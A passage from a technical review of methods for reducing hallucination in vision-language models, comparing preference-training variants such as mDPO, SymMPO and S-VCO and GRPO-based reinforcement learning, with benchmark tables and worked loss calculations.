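| Training | AMBER: answers with a hallucination (%) | AMBER: visible objects covered (%) | Object HalBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| Preference training only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2 | 50.4 | 16.0 |

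Preference training without the initial fine-tuning still cut the hallucination rate on AMBER by about a third, which also contradicts the claim of "never". Some of this drop may occur because training made the model's own errors less probable, which doesn't require the model to learn the corrections. Adding the fine-tuning halved the remaining rate. This is good evidence that using both steps works, but weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, because fine-tuning also gives the model extra training on good answers.

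OPA-DPO beat RLAIF-V on both tests in the table with less than a third of the data. However, it took its prompts from RLAIF-V's dataset and used that dataset's preferred answers as its separate set of good answers, so the 4,800 examples already included the results of RLAIF-V's labelling. RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench, with hallucinations in 38% of its answers compared with 45% for OPA-DPO.

The trained model also describes less, and its coverage fell by almost four points. On POPE, it answered "yes" less often, which lowered its accuracy from 84.9% to 82.6%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it has become slightly conservative and leaves out some ambiguous details.

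### Easy and difficult pairs

Automatic methods can produce many pairs in which the error is obvious. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO quickly learns to tell the answers in these pairs apart but makes much less progress on pairs with subtle differences. The study used the BPO dataset for training, whose 180,000 rejected answers come from weakening the image or having a language model insert errors.

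They estimate the difficulty of a pair with two existing models. CLIP scores how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B gives each answer a log-probability. A large gap in favour of the preferred answer marks an easy pair. After converting each gap to a number between 0 and 1, they take a weighted average of the two and add 1. The result, b, multiplies the difference in implicit reward in the DPO loss:

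L = −log σ(b [r(y₁) − r(y₀)])

The strength of an update is proportional to b σ(−b × gap), where the gap is the current difference in implicit reward. At the start the gap is zero, so the easiest pairs (b = 2) have twice the influence of the hardest (b = 1). Once the gap reaches 2, the values are 0.04 for the easiest pairs and 0.12 for the hardest, so the easiest have less than a third of the influence. The method therefore stops training on easy pairs earlier instead of ignoring them.

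| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER: answers with a hallucination (%) | AMBER: visible objects covered (%) | GQA: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.4 | 51.0 | 62.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 35.7 | 58.4 | 45.3 |
| DA-DPO | 28.0 | 57.4 | 59.8 |

Ordinary DPO made the descriptions more complete but hardly reduced hallucination, and accuracy on GQA's questions about photographs dropped by almost 17 points. The weighting reversed most of that drop.

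Some of the hardest pairs are mislabelled, so the hardest are not always the most useful. Qiu and colleagues mention cases in which the rejected answer was correct. When they split the data into four parts by CLIP's estimate of difficulty and trained on each separately, the hardest quarter gave a hallucination rate of 41.3% on Object HalBench and the easiest gave 52.7%. When they used LLaVA's estimate, the four rates were between 42.3% and 48.3%, in no clear order. Difficulty is thus hard to measure, and which pairs to favour can depend on the estimate used.

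### Pairs that start from the image

A judge can only choose among the answers it receives, so if language priors shaped all of them, even the best may be poor. Nam and Jeong's method, ViPSy, therefore gives the model hints about the image before it writes the answers.

The model being trained captions a photograph several times, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large makes a picture from each caption. Qwen2.5-VL-72B compares each picture with the photograph, lists the objects they share, and merges the lists into a hint. The model then describes the photograph eight times with the hint in its prompt, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B picks the best and worst descriptions. DPO trains the model on this pair without the hint, so the finished model doesn't need one.

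Real objects should recur across the drawings, but so will an object that the model invents in every caption, and only the comparison with the photograph can exclude it. An object that no caption mentions will probably be missing from the hint.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 51.3% to 4.0%, and the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.8% to 9.6%. The CV-Bench score rose from 61.9 to 64.4, whereas it didn't rise after RLAIF-V training. The main comparison leaves out AMBER's coverage score, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions became less complete.

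Most of the improvement came from sampling the model's own answers and having a much stronger model choose between them. Without any hint, this procedure cut the average of five hallucination rates from 25.2% to 7.1%. The average fell to 4.8% with hints from simple crops of the photograph and to 3.7% with hints from the drawings.

Newer models improved far less. The same average fell from 9.5% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 8.7% to 6.8% for InternVL3.5-8B. Large improvements on LLaVA-1.5, still the usual test model in this research, are therefore a poor guide to how much a current model will improve.

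### Human and model labels compared

Model labels cost less than human labels. Collecting RLAIF-V's data for LLaVA-1.5-7B took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours, for at most 32,000 pairs. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, this is about $770, while LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 human comparisons cost $3,000. Developers can also afford to repeat the labelling whenever the model changes, which they rarely can with human labellers.

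Few experiments fairly compare the quality of human and model labels. Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO, once on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labelled, and once on the 10,000 human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate was 54.7% before training, 49.0% after training on GPT-4V's labels, and 58.3% after training on the human ones. On MMHal-Bench, training on GPT-4V's labels raised the rate from 57% to 65%, while training on the human labels left it unchanged. Neither source was clearly better, and the answers in the two datasets came from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the labels.

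Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* that a model judging its own answers may overlook the image just as it did when writing them, and so miss some of its errors. They therefore combine the model's own probability for each sentence with a CLIP score for how well the sentence matches the image. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, 48.3% of captions contained an invented object before training, compared with 37.0% after training with self-judging alone and 28.0% with the CLIP score added.

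However, this score comes from the same type of vision encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses. For instance, CLIP's summary vectors barely distinguish left from right, so the score can hardly correct left-right errors. A judge with a different encoder or a higher resolution would be a better safeguard.

Judges that agree can still share the same errors. Nam and Jeong found that Qwen3-VL-30B and GPT-5 mini made the same choice as Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 98.4% and 95.8% of cases, respectively. This shows that the method does not depend on one particular judge, but three models that all misread a clock in the same way would also agree. Only a check by people or against known facts can reveal such errors.

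This is one reason MM-RLHF used paid human annotators, one of whom noticed that the geometry question was unanswerable when GPT-4o had not. Checking claims one at a time could also miss this, because each step of a calculation may look plausible. People are also better at judging whether an answer is useful, which a count of rejected claims doesn't measure.

Human and model feedback can complement each other. Yu and colleagues found that adding RLHF-V's human corrections to RLAIF-V's data reduced invented objects further. In MiniCPM-V 4.5, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the quality of final answers during reinforcement learning, and a separate DPO stage uses model-checked claims to reduce hallucination.

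## Making the learned preference depend on the image

A model can learn from preference pairs without using the images in them. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on 10,000 pairs with ordinary DPO. When they repeated the training with every image removed, the model did about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better.

Ordinary DPO had raised Bunny's average score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that the images could explain. The pairs came from VLFeedback, not from Bunny's own answers, which may have limited what Bunny could learn from them. Still, Bunny could apparently have learned the same things from the text alone.

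### How wording alone can lower the loss

DPO's loss falls whenever the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Suppose a question is about the gender of a motorcycle's rider, the preferred answer is "There is no rider" and the rejected answer is "A woman". The model can lower the loss by checking the image for a rider, or by learning that a denial is usually the better answer to such questions. In the second case, it will also answer "There is no rider" when the image shows one.

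Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, adds two terms to the loss. Let

g(y, v) = log π(y | v, x) − log π_ref(y | v, x)

be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer y, given image v and question x. With y₁ for the preferred answer, y₀ for the rejected one and v′ for a damaged copy of the image, the three terms are

L_pair = −log σ(β [g(y₁, v) − g(y₀, v)])

L_image = −log σ(β [g(y₁, v) − g(y₁, v′)])

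L_anchor = −log σ(β g(y₁, v) − δ)

and the total loss is their sum. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.1 and δ to 0. The first term is ordinary DPO. The second keeps the answer the same and changes only the image. The third, the anchor, rises if the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model, which can happen in ordinary DPO.

The table shows invented values for two ways of lowering the DPO loss.

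| | Start | Wording alone | Using the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(y₁, v): preferred answer, real image | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| g(y₀, v): rejected answer, real image | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| g(y₁, v′): preferred answer, damaged image | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| L_pair | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| L_image | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| L_anchor | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The ordinary DPO term is the same in both cases. The image term stays at 0.693 if the preferred answer has become more probable whatever the image shows, so it can be used to detect this shortcut when the ordinary term cannot.

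However, the image term measures only change since the start of training. A model that already relied heavily on the image still starts with a loss of 0.693 and can lower it only by making the answer depend on the image even more. The loss also falls if the answer just becomes less probable with the damaged image, which doesn't help a user who sends an intact one.

### What mDPO gained and what it cost

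Wang and colleagues compared mDPO with ordinary DPO on the same 10,000 pairs. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object | AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER: visible objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| with DPO | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
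| with mDPO | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| with DPO | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| with mDPO | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

On Object HalBench, mDPO removed invented objects from about 48 of Bunny's 300 descriptions, while ordinary DPO made no real difference. Bunny's coverage of real objects also fell, by an amount Wang and colleagues call minor. Its CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 9.8% to 4.9%, which, together with the drop in coverage, suggests that it mentioned about 58% fewer invented objects and 11% fewer real ones. Because its descriptions contain far more real objects than invented ones, it dropped roughly 1.7 real objects for every invented one. mDPO also reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5, without lowering coverage below the original model's.

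About half of Bunny's gain on MMHal-Bench from using mDPO instead of DPO came from the 12 questions with a false premise, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model can score well on those questions by checking the image, but also by denying premises too readily. On questions about attributes, the original Bunny scored 3.92, compared with 3.25 after DPO and 3.08 after mDPO.

The image term mattered more than the anchor. Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.3% without the image term, compared with 34.3% without the anchor. Wang and colleagues also tried anchors that push down the rejected answer and the damaged image, but these brought no clear improvement.

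mDPO damages an image by cropping it at random and keeping less than a fifth of it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the range as 1% to 20% of the original area. Random crops harmed RLHF-V's training, but mDPO uses the cropped image in the rejected example, so its mismatch with the text is intended.

Other choices worked less well for Bunny. The rate on Object HalBench was 33.7% with crops that kept 20% to 50% of the image and 32.3% with a standard set of mild random alterations. It was 40.7% with an unrelated image, about the same as without the image term. Wang and colleagues suggest that an unrelated image is too easy to reject, while a mildly altered one may not be clearly worse than the original.

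### Comparing answers instead of images

mDPO's image term does not follow from the derivation of DPO. In that derivation, the term β log Z cancels because both answers belong to the same image and question. With two images there are two values of Z, and the difference between them remains. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that mDPO and similar methods simply leave it out.

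Their own method, SymMPO, pairs each image with a similar one and obtains a correct answer for each. The correct answer for one image then serves as the rejected answer for the other. Each comparison is between two answers about the same image, so Z cancels again. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with three methods on data from the same 21,400 images and questions.

| Training | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object (%) | MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination (%) | AMBER: accuracy on yes/no questions (%) |
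|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 56.2 | 71.8 |
| DPO | 12.9 | 49.0 | 71.3 |
| mDPO | 19.9 | 50.0 | 80.6 |
| SymMPO | 19.5 | 42.7 | 82.6 |

Ordinary DPO reduced invented objects the most here, whereas it had done little in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The difference is probably due to the data. Liu and colleagues sampled answers from the model itself and had a language model rewrite them, so their pairs contained LLaVA's own errors. The comparison between images still helped with the yes/no questions.

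Liu and colleagues suspect that DPO did better on Object HalBench because their pairs contain noise about fine details. But DPO learned from the same kind of pairs, so the noise can explain the difference only if the added terms made it matter more. DPO may also have produced shorter descriptions, which their main results do not rule out.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, tried to measure the effect of the missing Z. When the second image was synthetic, a model trained with a loss that compared images scored 1.97 points lower than one trained with a loss that compared answers. When the second image was an edited copy, the gap was 0.56 points. The two losses differ in more than Z, so these figures are at best an upper estimate of its effect. Their own method, IC-VCO, puts both images in the prompt with an instruction to answer about the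 first or the second, so Z cancels again.

Deng and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that the anchor helps. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, IC-VCO raised the average score over five benchmarks from 59.14 to 63.35 with the anchor and to 61.15 without it.

### Several negative images

A single damaged image shows the model only one way in which an answer can fail to match. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, use three other photographs per example instead. Their method, MISP-DPO, selects them from COCO to differ from the original in varied ways, such as in their objects, colours or layout. For N negative images, the image term becomes

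L = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(β [g(y₁, vᵢ) − g(y₁, v)]))

With one negative image, this loss is the same as mDPO's image term. With three negative images, it starts at log 4 = 1.386 and stays there if the image makes no difference. If training has produced a reward gap of 1 for two of the negative images and 0 for the third, the loss is 1.006 and the third image accounts for 58% of the next update. Training therefore concentrates on the mismatch that the model has not yet learned.

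Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on more than 5,000 of RLHF-V's corrections. The share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination fell from 51.0% to 37.5% with ordinary DPO, 36.5% with three random photographs and 32.3% with selected ones. The benchmark has 96 questions, so using selected photographs led to five fewer answers with hallucinations than DPO. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate fell from 18.1% to 11.5% with either DPO or MISP-DPO. Three photographs worked best, and using five lowered scores on HallusionBench.

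mDPO did poorly in this comparison, with 49.8% for LLaVA-1.5. However, Li and colleagues ran it with its original β of 0.1 and their own method with 0.5, after finding that 0.1 worked badly for theirs. The gap between the two may therefore owe something to the settings.

### Giving more weight to visual words

Other methods leave the pairs alone and change how much each word counts. V-DPO and TPO, both from 2024, favour words whose probability depends strongly on the image. Zhang and colleagues object that the model has already learned to see what those words describe. Their method, UE-DPO, instead gives extra weight to overlooked details, like the ships in their example. For each word a in the preferred answer, they compute

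u = s(â | v) − s(a | v)

where s is the model's raw score for a word given the clear image, and â is the word it would predict from a noisy copy. If the clear image gives "people" a score of 12 and "ships" only 9, and the noisy copy also leads to "people", then u is 3. The weight rises with u, from 1 to at most 1.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and only for the 40% of words that the noise affects least. In the rejected answer, the method reduces the weight of some image-dependent words to as little as 0.7, so that training doesn't penalize correct details.

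After training on RLHF-V's corrections, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 22.9% of its AMBER descriptions with ordinary DPO and 17.4% with UE-DPO. With RLAIF-V's pairs, the rates were 13.4% and 12.5%, a difference of about nine descriptions out of 1,004, which could be chance. Starting from ordinary DPO on RLHF-V's corrections, switching to RLAIF-V's pairs therefore reduced hallucination more than switching to UE-DPO.

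For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, UE-DPO reduced the AMBER rate from 44.4% to 14.7%, while DPO reduced it to 22.6%. But accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 90.0% to 85.1% with UE-DPO and 86.2% with DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to the model becoming more cautious and answering "yes" less often.

Penalizing what a model writes without the image is less successful. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer questions without the image and used these blind answers as the rejected ones in DPO. Accuracy fell on two of POPE's three versions, and CHAIR did not change significantly. Shin also gave extra weight to words that seemed to come from the language prior, but the weights averaged only 1.03 and the weighting had no measurable effect. Blind answers can contain a lot that is correct, and training on these pairs penalizes that too.

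### Ordered views of the same image

Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, use an improved image as well as a damaged one. They first found that enlarging the regions where LLaVA-1.5's attention focused raised its accuracy on TextVQA from 49.3% to 58.1% without any training. Their method, OPPO, trains the model to give a correct answer the highest probability with the enlarged view, a lower one with the normal image, and the lowest with a noisy image. It also gives extra weight to the words where the two answers differ.

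The table shows the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination, in percent.

| Model | Start | DPO | mDPO | OPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.4 | 34.5 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 49.7 | 38.3 | 28.6 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.1 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 19.2 |

The large lead on LLaVA-1.5 may come partly from the data. All of mDPO's AMBER results for this model match those that Wang and colleagues published, which suggests that mDPO was trained on their VLFeedback pairs, while OPPO's training data included pairs from RLAIF-V. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the three models, mDPO did no better than DPO, and OPPO was ahead of DPO by about 13 descriptions out of 1,004.

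Zou and colleagues also tested enlarging the wrong part of the image. On Object HalBench, LLaVA-NeXT invented objects in 11.3% of descriptions before training and 4.3% after OPPO. When they shifted the enlarged regions at random, the rate was 7.5%, so over half of the improvement did not depend on enlarging the relevant part of the image.

### Learning to look or learning to detect damage

A model can lower mDPO's image loss by detecting that an image is a small crop and making every detailed answer less probable. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, argue that cropped and noisy images encourage this shortcut, because the model can reject them without checking any detail against the text.

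Their results for mDPO give some support to this. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B with mDPO on about 10,000 VLFeedback pairs left its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench at 57%. Its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 53.2% on CV-Bench, a perception test, and from 46.4% to 41.7% on TextVQA. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered CV-Bench accuracy less, to 57.0%, and raised TextVQA accuracy to 49.2%. For LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, however, mDPO reduced hallucination from 46% to 42% and left accuracy on both tests almost unchanged.

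Wu and colleagues replace the damaged copy with an intact image that contradicts the answer in one respect, such as an object, a colour, a count or a position. Their method, S-VCO, uses each image once as the right image and once as the wrong one, which blocks the shortcut. Suppose the second image is an edited photograph, and the model learns to make every answer less probable for edited photographs, so that g falls by 5. With β = 0.1, this lowers the image term from 0.693 to 0.474 when the edited photograph is the wrong image, which is the only case in a one-sided loss. When the edited photograph is the right image, the term rises to 0.974. The average of the two cases is 0.724, so the shortcut leaves the loss higher than if the model had learned nothing.

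Training with S-VCO on 11,000 such pairs reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 57% to 46% and raised its CV-Bench score to 63.5%. Much of the benefit came from the data, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 53% and 63.2%. The effect of the symmetry is harder to assess, because LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's hallucination rate was 35% with it and 39% without it, a difference of about four answers.

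Deng and colleagues make the contrast smaller still. When a rejected answer mentions a detail missing from the photograph, they use an image editor to add it to a copy, which makes the answer true of the copy. The edited copies scored 94.7 for CLIP similarity to the originals, compared with 72.9 for images generated from scratch. The edited pairs were harder to learn, but using edited instead of generated images in mDPO raised its average across five benchmarks by only 0.4 to 0.5 points. The model can also fail to learn from a small edit if the encoder's output doesn't reflect the change.

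Results are mixed on how best to damage the image. Fu and colleagues found that moderate noise worked best for CHiP, since too little leaves the two images nearly identical. *PEA-DPO* (2026) reports better results from removing the content that matters for the answer than from random masks, crops or a black image. But in *MCM-DPO* (2025), which trains models to write image descriptions for web pages, the choice made little difference. The CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human text, was 208 with noisy images, 205 with crops and 200 with black ones. A black image can teach the model only that a picture is missing, so that signal may be enough to produce much of the CIDEr gain.

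Reading text is a stricter test, because a model can rarely guess a serial number or a price. On KIE-HVQA, Zou and colleagues' baseline model answered 43.5% of questions correctly before preference training, 29.0% after DPO, 27.8% after mDPO and 31.6% after OPPO. Adding image comparisons did not prevent most of the loss. Zou and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the benchmark's long instructions, which the trained models may follow less well.

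A developer can check for the shortcut with a set of edited image pairs kept out of training. If the model has learned to use the image, each answer should be more probable with the image it describes than with the other image in the pair, and by a larger margin than before training. A model that only detects damage will distinguish photographs from crops, but its margin on these pairs will not grow. The developer can also repeat Wang and colleagues' first experiment by training a second copy with the images removed, since any improvement this copy shares did not require the images.

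## Reinforcement learning for visual reasoning

Since early 2025, developers have increasingly trained vision-language models on questions with a known answer, such as the size of an angle in a diagram. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards correct answers. Nobody has to compare answers, and there is no reward model for the policy to exploit. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model released in January 2025, made this approach popular, and developers soon applied its training method, GRPO, to questions about images.

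The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can receive it even when its reasoning describes things the image does not show. The model can also improve without learning anything from the images, as in mDPO's test with the images removed.

### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question from the policy and compares their rewards. Suppose a photograph shows four chairs, with people sitting on two, and the question asks how many chairs are free. The policy writes four answers.

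| Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| four chairs, two people | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| five chairs, three people | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| four chairs, one person | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| three chairs, two people | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where Rᵢ is its reward. Here the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and that of the others −0.58.

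If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their correctness. For a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, a group of four answers has only a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴) of including both right and wrong answers. DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, therefore discards groups that are all right or all wrong and samples others to replace them.

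The rest resembles PPO, except that the group's average replaces the value model. For an answer of T tokens, training raises

(1/T) Σₜ min(ρₜAᵢ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

averaged over the group, where ρₜ is again the token's new probability divided by its old one. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The second answer in the table invents a chair and a person, but the two errors cancel out, so training makes "five chairs" more probable. The third answer counts the chairs correctly, but training makes that count less probable because a later step was wrong. Over many samples, training should still favor accurate observations, because invented ones seldom cancel out. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so an answer with invented observations can still be rewarded.

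This matters because most errors arise in perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts to perception, 41% to inferences about things the image does not directly show, and 5% to faulty logic.

### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the original versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which do not reason at length before answering. The reasoning models did worse than the originals on five benchmarks that mainly test perception, including MMVP and MMHal-Bench, at both 3 and 7 billion weights. One reasoning model counted three people in a picture that showed four.

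The group also built RH-Bench, which has 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on perception. The table shows accuracy for the models with 7 billion weights. Developers trained some of these models with reinforcement learning (RL) alone, and had others imitate written reasoning first.

| Model | Training | Perception (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | imitation, then RL | 55.7 | 44.2 |
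| OpenVLThinker | imitation, then RL | 59.2 | 48.9 |
| MM-R1 | RL only | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| MM-Eureka | RL only | 62.0 | 54.0 |
| Ocean-R1 | RL only | 62.3 | 51.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | RL only | 63.3 | 50.4 |

The two models that began with imitation did worst on both kinds of question. Imitation may have brought back the guessing problem, if the written reasoning mentioned details that the model could not make out. But the models also differ in their training data, and Liu and colleagues did not retrain any of them, so they describe their conclusions as observational. Among three smaller models, one that began with imitation did better on perception than one trained only by reinforcement learning.

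Reinforcement learning does not always increase hallucination. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three models with DAPO on questions about whether statements match an image. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell slightly in all three models, from 33.4% to 30.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The outcome may have differed because their questions were about visible details, whereas many reasoning models learn mostly from mathematics.

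The length of the reasoning also affects accuracy. Liu and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's internal vectors during long and short reasoning, then added or subtracted a multiple of it to lengthen or shorten the model's reasoning. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning grew longer. The best length was greater for mathematics than for MMHal-Bench, and leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both kinds of task.

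### Whether attention explains the errors

Liu and colleagues attribute the extra hallucinations to a shift in attention. Compared with Qwen2.5-VL, their reasoning models paid more attention to the instruction and less to image tokens, especially in the deeper layers. When the researchers lengthened the reasoning, attention to the image fell further. In one example, the model correctly identified a grey wall after reasoning of normal length but not after longer reasoning.

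Some decline in the image's share of attention is inevitable as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over 576 image tokens, 40 instruction tokens and its own output, the image would get 80% of the attention after 100 tokens of output but only 47% after 600. Text length cannot be the whole explanation, because the instruction's share should shrink in the same way, and it grew.

A model can still use information from the image when its attention to the image is low, because a token early in the reasoning can collect a detail from the image and later tokens can get the detail from that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) compared how much attention R1-OneVision's final answers gave to the image and to the reasoning, and the image got less than 4%. This does no harm if the reasoning describes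 the image correctly, but it leaves little chance of correcting the description if it is wrong.

Ma and colleagues also point out that attention to the image declines in models without explicit reasoning. They looked for a cause specific to reasoning models and found that steps based on loose association contained about five times as many hallucinations as other steps. GPT-5 labelled the steps, and three annotators checked the labels. The result is partly true by definition, because a step that moves away from the image is more likely to contain something the image does not support.

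Lengthening the reasoning changes both attention and the text, so it cannot separate their effects on the errors. Ma and colleagues instead changed how the model chose words. During associative steps, they lowered the probability of words for which the image tokens gave an uncertain signal. For GRIT-3B, another reasoning model, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 23.8% to 16.0%. Word choice at those steps therefore contributes to the errors, but attention may also contribute.

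### Training with the image removed

In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank image or one from another problem, and in others they kept the diagrams but removed the question text. They tested all the models with the correct images and full questions. The table shows average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks.

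| Training | 3 billion weights (%) | 7 billion weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Correct images | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Random images | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| Question text removed | 42.3 | 53.5 |

With blank images, the smaller model got half of the usual improvement and the larger model 86% of it. The larger model did 0.7 points better with random images than with correct ones, but this difference is too small to suggest that wrong images help.

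Before training, the larger model solved 9.7% of Geometry3K problems with a blank image, by making up the missing measurements or by luck. The reward reinforced the reasoning in those answers, and the rate rose to 14.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of this reasoning was sound apart from its invented premises, so the model learned to reason better in general. This explanation fits their finding that ordinary GRPO raised accuracy by 5.0 points on problems whose text contains most of the information, but by only 1.7 points on problems that depend mostly on the diagram.

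The trained models still use images when answering. The accuracy of the larger model trained with ordinary GRPO fell from 53.5% to 30.7% when the test images were replaced with blank ones. This kind of test shows whether a model uses the image, but not whether it learned to do so from the training images.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, found a similar result with grey images, which gave 52% of the usual improvement in a model with 3 billion parameters and 78% in one with 7 billion. They then designed a task that the model cannot solve without the image. Each image is a plot of labelled points, and a typical question is "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" In a second version of the plot, that point has moved, so the same question has a different answer.

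The larger model's accuracy on more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5% after it was trained on 2,880 such questions with ordinary GRPO. Training on grey images brought almost no improvement. The researchers froze the encoder and projector, so each plot's image tokens were the same before and after training, and the language model had learned to use them better.

The shortcut returned when Ye and colleagues kept the plots but added captions from which the model could work out the answer. The model earned the reward just as often in training, but its improvement on plots without captions fell from 32 to 12 points.

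In practice, developers would mix such tasks with ordinary ones. Training on a mixture with one third plots brought an improvement of 27.5 points, compared with 33.0 for an equally long run on plots alone. But the mixture raised accuracy on ordinary questions only from 50.9% to 51.9%, whereas training on ordinary questions alone raised it to 54.8%.

Training for longer on ordinary problems can damage perception. In two runs of 400 steps on Geometry3K, with the correct images and a trainable encoder, accuracy on the benchmark rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

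### Errors in the reasoning and errors in the answer

*Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers had reasoning models describe COCO photographs and checked the reasoning and the final description separately for invented objects. The descriptions almost never contained invented objects when the reasoning had none, but most did when the reasoning had some.

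The results are compatible because the answers differ in how much of the reasoning they repeat. A description repeats much of it, so a chair invented in the reasoning is likely to reappear in the description. The answer to a geometry problem is a single number, which can be right even if the reasoning was wrong. Fang and colleagues' finding also allows for wrong reasoning that sometimes leads to a right answer, because it mainly concerns what happens when the reasoning is free of errors.

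Their comparison doesn't prove that error-free reasoning causes error-free descriptions, because a photograph with few objects makes errors less likely in both. A stronger test would be to correct the reasoning for a difficult photograph and have the model write the description again.

### Giving more credit to visual words

One remedy is to stop crediting every token equally. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much each token depends on the image:

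S = KL(π(· | image) ‖ π(· | masked image))

where π gives the probabilities of the next token. Suppose the model gives "four" a probability of 80% and "six" 20% with the image, and the reverse with the masked copy. Then S is 0.8 log 4 − 0.2 log 4 = 0.83. For a word such as "the", which the text alone makes likely, S is close to zero.

Their method, VPPO, updates the model only on the 40% of tokens with the highest S. It also gives somewhat more weight to answers whose tokens, on average, depend more on the image. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight benchmarks, most of them in mathematics.

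| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 57.0 |
| GRPO | 53.1 | 62.6 |
| DAPO | 55.0 | 63.5 |
| VPPO | 57.5 | 64.6 |

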